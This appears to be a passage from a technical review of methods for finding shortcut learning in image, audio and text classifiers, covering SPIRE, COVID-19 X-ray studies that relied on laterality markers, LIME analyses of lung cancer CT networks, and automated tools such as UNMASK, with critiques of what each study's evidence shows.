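SPIRE uses photographs that contain two objects, covers one with a grey box, and counts how often the network's prediction for the other changes. When Plumb and colleagues covered the people in photographs that also showed a tennis racket, the prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time, although the racket was still visible.

The test was repeated for about 2,700 pairs of objects that occurred together in at least 25 training photographs. In 29 pairs, covering one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this. If each pair had only 25 photographs and a true rate of 10%, the expected number of pairs reaching 40% would be about 0.2.

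The list included pairs that counting objects in the training data would not have revealed. People appear in 54% of all the photographs and in 54% of those with a toothbrush, yet the network relied on people to detect toothbrushes. In another pair, the network used the presence of a cat as evidence against a tie. Conversely, in a separate experiment that made objects occur together more often, the networks showed little sign of using even a strong correlation for 5 of 13 pairs.

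When Plumb and colleagues removed the person from one photograph, the network failed to detect the racket. It still reported a racket when they removed only the racket. A gradient map for the original photograph might lead a viewer to conclude that the network ignored the person.

#### Testing them

A grey box can change a prediction regardless of what it covers. Plumb and colleagues checked for this across all the pairs and found that covering an object changed the prediction a median of 7.7% of the time and an average of 10.0%. This makes it unlikely that grey boxes alone explain the 29 patterns, but the control isn't matched for size. People often fill more of a photograph than a typical object does, so covering a background area of equal size would have been a fairer comparison.

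Their second check used unedited photographs. The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when no one was. In photographs without rackets, its accuracy was only half a percentage point lower when a person was present. That small difference matters because photographs without rackets are so common that they account for roughly 40% of the network's mistakes about rackets. For most of the 29 patterns, the differences between groups were in the expected direction.

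#### Repairing the network

A developer could discourage the shortcut by training the network on rackets whose owners are hidden behind grey boxes. But then every grey box would accompany a racket, and the network could learn to use the box. SPIRE balances the edits to avoid this. Suppose 200 training photographs are split as follows:

| Contents | Original | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 90 |
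| Racket only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Of the 80 images added to each of the two middle rows, 40 are made by covering an object and 40 by pasting one in. After these additions, the presence of a person does not help predict whether there is a racket, and neither does a grey box or a pasted object. When the classes are unequal in size, SPIRE uses a different procedure with the same aim.

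Plumb and colleagues retrained the relevant parts of the network's final layer on altered photographs for all 29 patterns. They measured average precision, which combines precision and recall over all cut-offs and is 100 for a perfect detector. "Balanced" means that photographs with and without the misleading object count equally. UnRel and SpatialSense are two other collections that show objects in unusual settings.

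| Photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original mix | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| COCO, balanced | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The repair reduced the differences in accuracy between photographs with and without the misleading object by an average of 14% when the target object was present and 28% when the target was absent. Most of the reliance on the misleading object therefore probably remained.

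It worked much better on a network that distinguished runways from streets. Removing the aeroplanes from runway pictures changed the network's prediction for 50.7% of them, and the repair raised balanced average precision from 48.9 to 83.2.

#### What SPIRE needs

SPIRE finds patterns using only the network's inputs and outputs, and the user doesn't have to guess which pair of objects matters. But it needs images in which someone has marked the objects, so it can't find an unmarked hospital tag.

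Plumb and colleagues reduced this work for photographs of skin lesions, where brightly coloured stickers were a shortcut. They grouped superpixels by colour, looked at samples from each of nine groups, and labelled the groups that contained stickers. This method found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of what it marked was correct. Text-recognition software could probably mark hospital tags in the same way, once someone suspects that text matters.

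### Two medical cases

#### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used several kinds of evidence. One of their training sets, like those in several earlier publications, took its 408 COVID-19 images from figures and websites and its 112,120 other images from a single US hospital. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

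DeGrave and colleagues explained the networks with Expected Gradients, a gradient method. The heat maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which, and these differed in style between the sources. They then tested the markers by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 in the other.

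As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only 4 raised the odds in the first image more than the marker did, and none lowered them more in the second. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive ones. This multiplied the odds by about 700, a larger increase than all but 4 of 1,000 random patches produced. These tests are strong evidence about the edited images, but a measure like the spurious score, calculated over hundreds of X-rays, would better show how general the effects are.

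The heat maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues think these highlights reflect differences in how patients stood, which is plausible, but they did not test either region by editing it.

The networks lost half their predictive performance on a second data set, which supports the broader claim that they used features specific to the data source. The researchers also tested other explanations for the loss, but it persisted in simpler models and when they counted as positive only X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

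They go further and conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They reason that the networks lost half of their performance on new data, and that some of the rest could come from features such as patient position, which differed in similar ways in both data sets. This is sensible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on such features.

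#### Lung cancer in CT scans

In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three different types of network to detect lung cancer in CT scans. The networks were 98.6%, 97.9% and 93.8% accurate. The correlation between any two networks' predictions was at least 0.99, but the correlation between their LIME explanations was only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach the same diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning.

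This conclusion rests on LIME alone. Using the same superpixels for all three networks rules out one source of disagreement, but the paper does not report how closely two runs on the same network agree. If repeated runs correlated at only 0.5 because of sampling noise, an observed correlation of 0.25 between networks would correspond to about 0.5 without the noise. The networks may also respond differently to missing regions while using similar features in complete scans.

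Poudel and Veksler also report that LIME highlighted mainly regions outside the lungs when the networks were wrong and inside them when they were right. The test set was a tenth of 1,190 scans, so the three accuracies imply only about a dozen mistakes in total. Poudel and Veksler connect the pattern with shortcut learning, but they did not edit the highlighted regions, compare groups of patients or test the networks on scans from another hospital. One could test the connection by replacing the area outside the lungs with the same area from another scan and comparing the effect with that of an equal-sized replacement inside the lungs.

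One recommendation is to check explanations against anatomical boundaries before clinical use. A network that uses a dark corner of the image only to correct for exposure could fail this check, while one that detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it could pass, because the drain lies inside the chest.

| Claim | Evidence from explanations | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 networks use laterality markers | Heat maps | Swapped markers, with random patches as a control |
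| They use shoulder position | Heat maps | Moved shoulders, with the same control |
| They use the diaphragm and heart outline | Heat maps | None of these features specifically |
| They use features specific to the source | Heat maps | Second data set |
| Lung cancer networks use different regions from one another | Low correlations between LIME explanations | None |
| Their mistakes come from regions outside the lungs | LIME on about a dozen mistakes | None |

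### Searching a data set or the inside of a network

Reading explanations one at a time is slow, so several recent methods automate part of the search for shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does this with local surrogates for audio. The method silences random 100-millisecond segments of a clip, fits a random forest to the classifier's outputs, and keeps the most important tenth of the clip. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then looks for sounds that recur across 30 clips of a class and keeps those that at least three of the six models reported.

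Five classifiers were trained on data in which one class always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. To check whether each had learned the shortcut, its accuracy was compared on clips with and without the accompanying sound. For example, recall on liquid sounds fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the clips no longer contained female speech. By this check, four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the explanation method clearly named it for three. For the fourth, which relied on wind to recognise birds, the method reported only "continuous sound". The fifth had not learned to use clock sounds to recognise dogs, and the method did not mention clocks.

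Bolaños and colleagues also stress that "laughter" was absent from the explanations of classifiers trained on clean data. But they probably explained those classifiers using clean clips, which contained no laughter to find. The dog classifier is better evidence against false alarms, because its training clips contained clocks.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate a correlation in the data from its use by the model. In a collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", with an odds ratio of 2.86, but that doesn't establish that a network uses the word. UNMASK proceeds as follows:

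1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, written as short programs that test whether a text has the pattern.
2. A statistical test keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A screening test checks whether the network over-predicts that label on texts that have the pattern but a different correct label.
4. A language model removes the pattern with a small edit that should preserve the meaning, and the program measures how far the label's probability falls.

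Of ten patterns in the sentence pairs, the tests confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same data. They confirmed none for sentiment classifiers. Studying only the data would not reveal these differences. The tests could attribute a fall in probability to the wrong pattern, because when a text contains several of the patterns, the editor by default tries to remove them together. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test on toxic comments, removing one pattern and keeping the others.

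Searching the data alone can also reveal possible shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test whether one property, such as sharpness, can separate COVID-19 X-rays from others. The tests revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Either property would be hard to show with LIME, but finding a shortcut in the data doesn't establish that a given network uses it.

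*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the network under examination with one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. If attributions over a whole data set rank the image regions in a similar order for both networks, the first may be using the attribute as a shortcut. The rankings could also match because both tasks happen to depend on the same part of the body, so confirming the shortcut would still require editing the images.

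Other methods look inside the network. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how features in a vision transformer contribute to one another, then looks for features that the network uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in a broad mix of images. It reports examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" that were found without anyone first inspecting explanations. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) scores neurons by how much they depend on misleading features, and finds that networks only partly separate these features from others. Switching off a few neurons may therefore remove useful information along with the shortcut.

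An older method by Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, compares two heat maps of each image and flags the image if they differ greatly. It flagged roughly 35% to 40% of the images in each test set. Many of these repeated the same few associations, and people had to decide which were real.

| Method | Access to the classifier | What else it needs |
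|---|---|---|
| SPIRE, finding patterns | Inputs and outputs | Images with marked objects |
| Bolaños and colleagues | Inputs and outputs | Audio clips, audio-language models and a language model |
| UNMASK, finding and confirming patterns | Inputs and outputs | Labelled training texts and language models |
| *Training certified detectives* | None | Labelled images |
| *Localising Shortcut Learning* | Enough to compute attributions | A second network trained on the sensitive attribute |
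| *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* | Internals | A broad mix of images of the class |
| Dammu and Shah | Gradients and internal activations | Labelled images and a person to confirm |

The engineer with the knee X-rays can query the network and may have access to its internals, but her X-rays probably don't have objects marked in them. She could use text-recognition software to list the words printed on the X-rays, paint over each word in turn as SPIRE does with objects, and rank the words by how often removing them changes the diagnosis.
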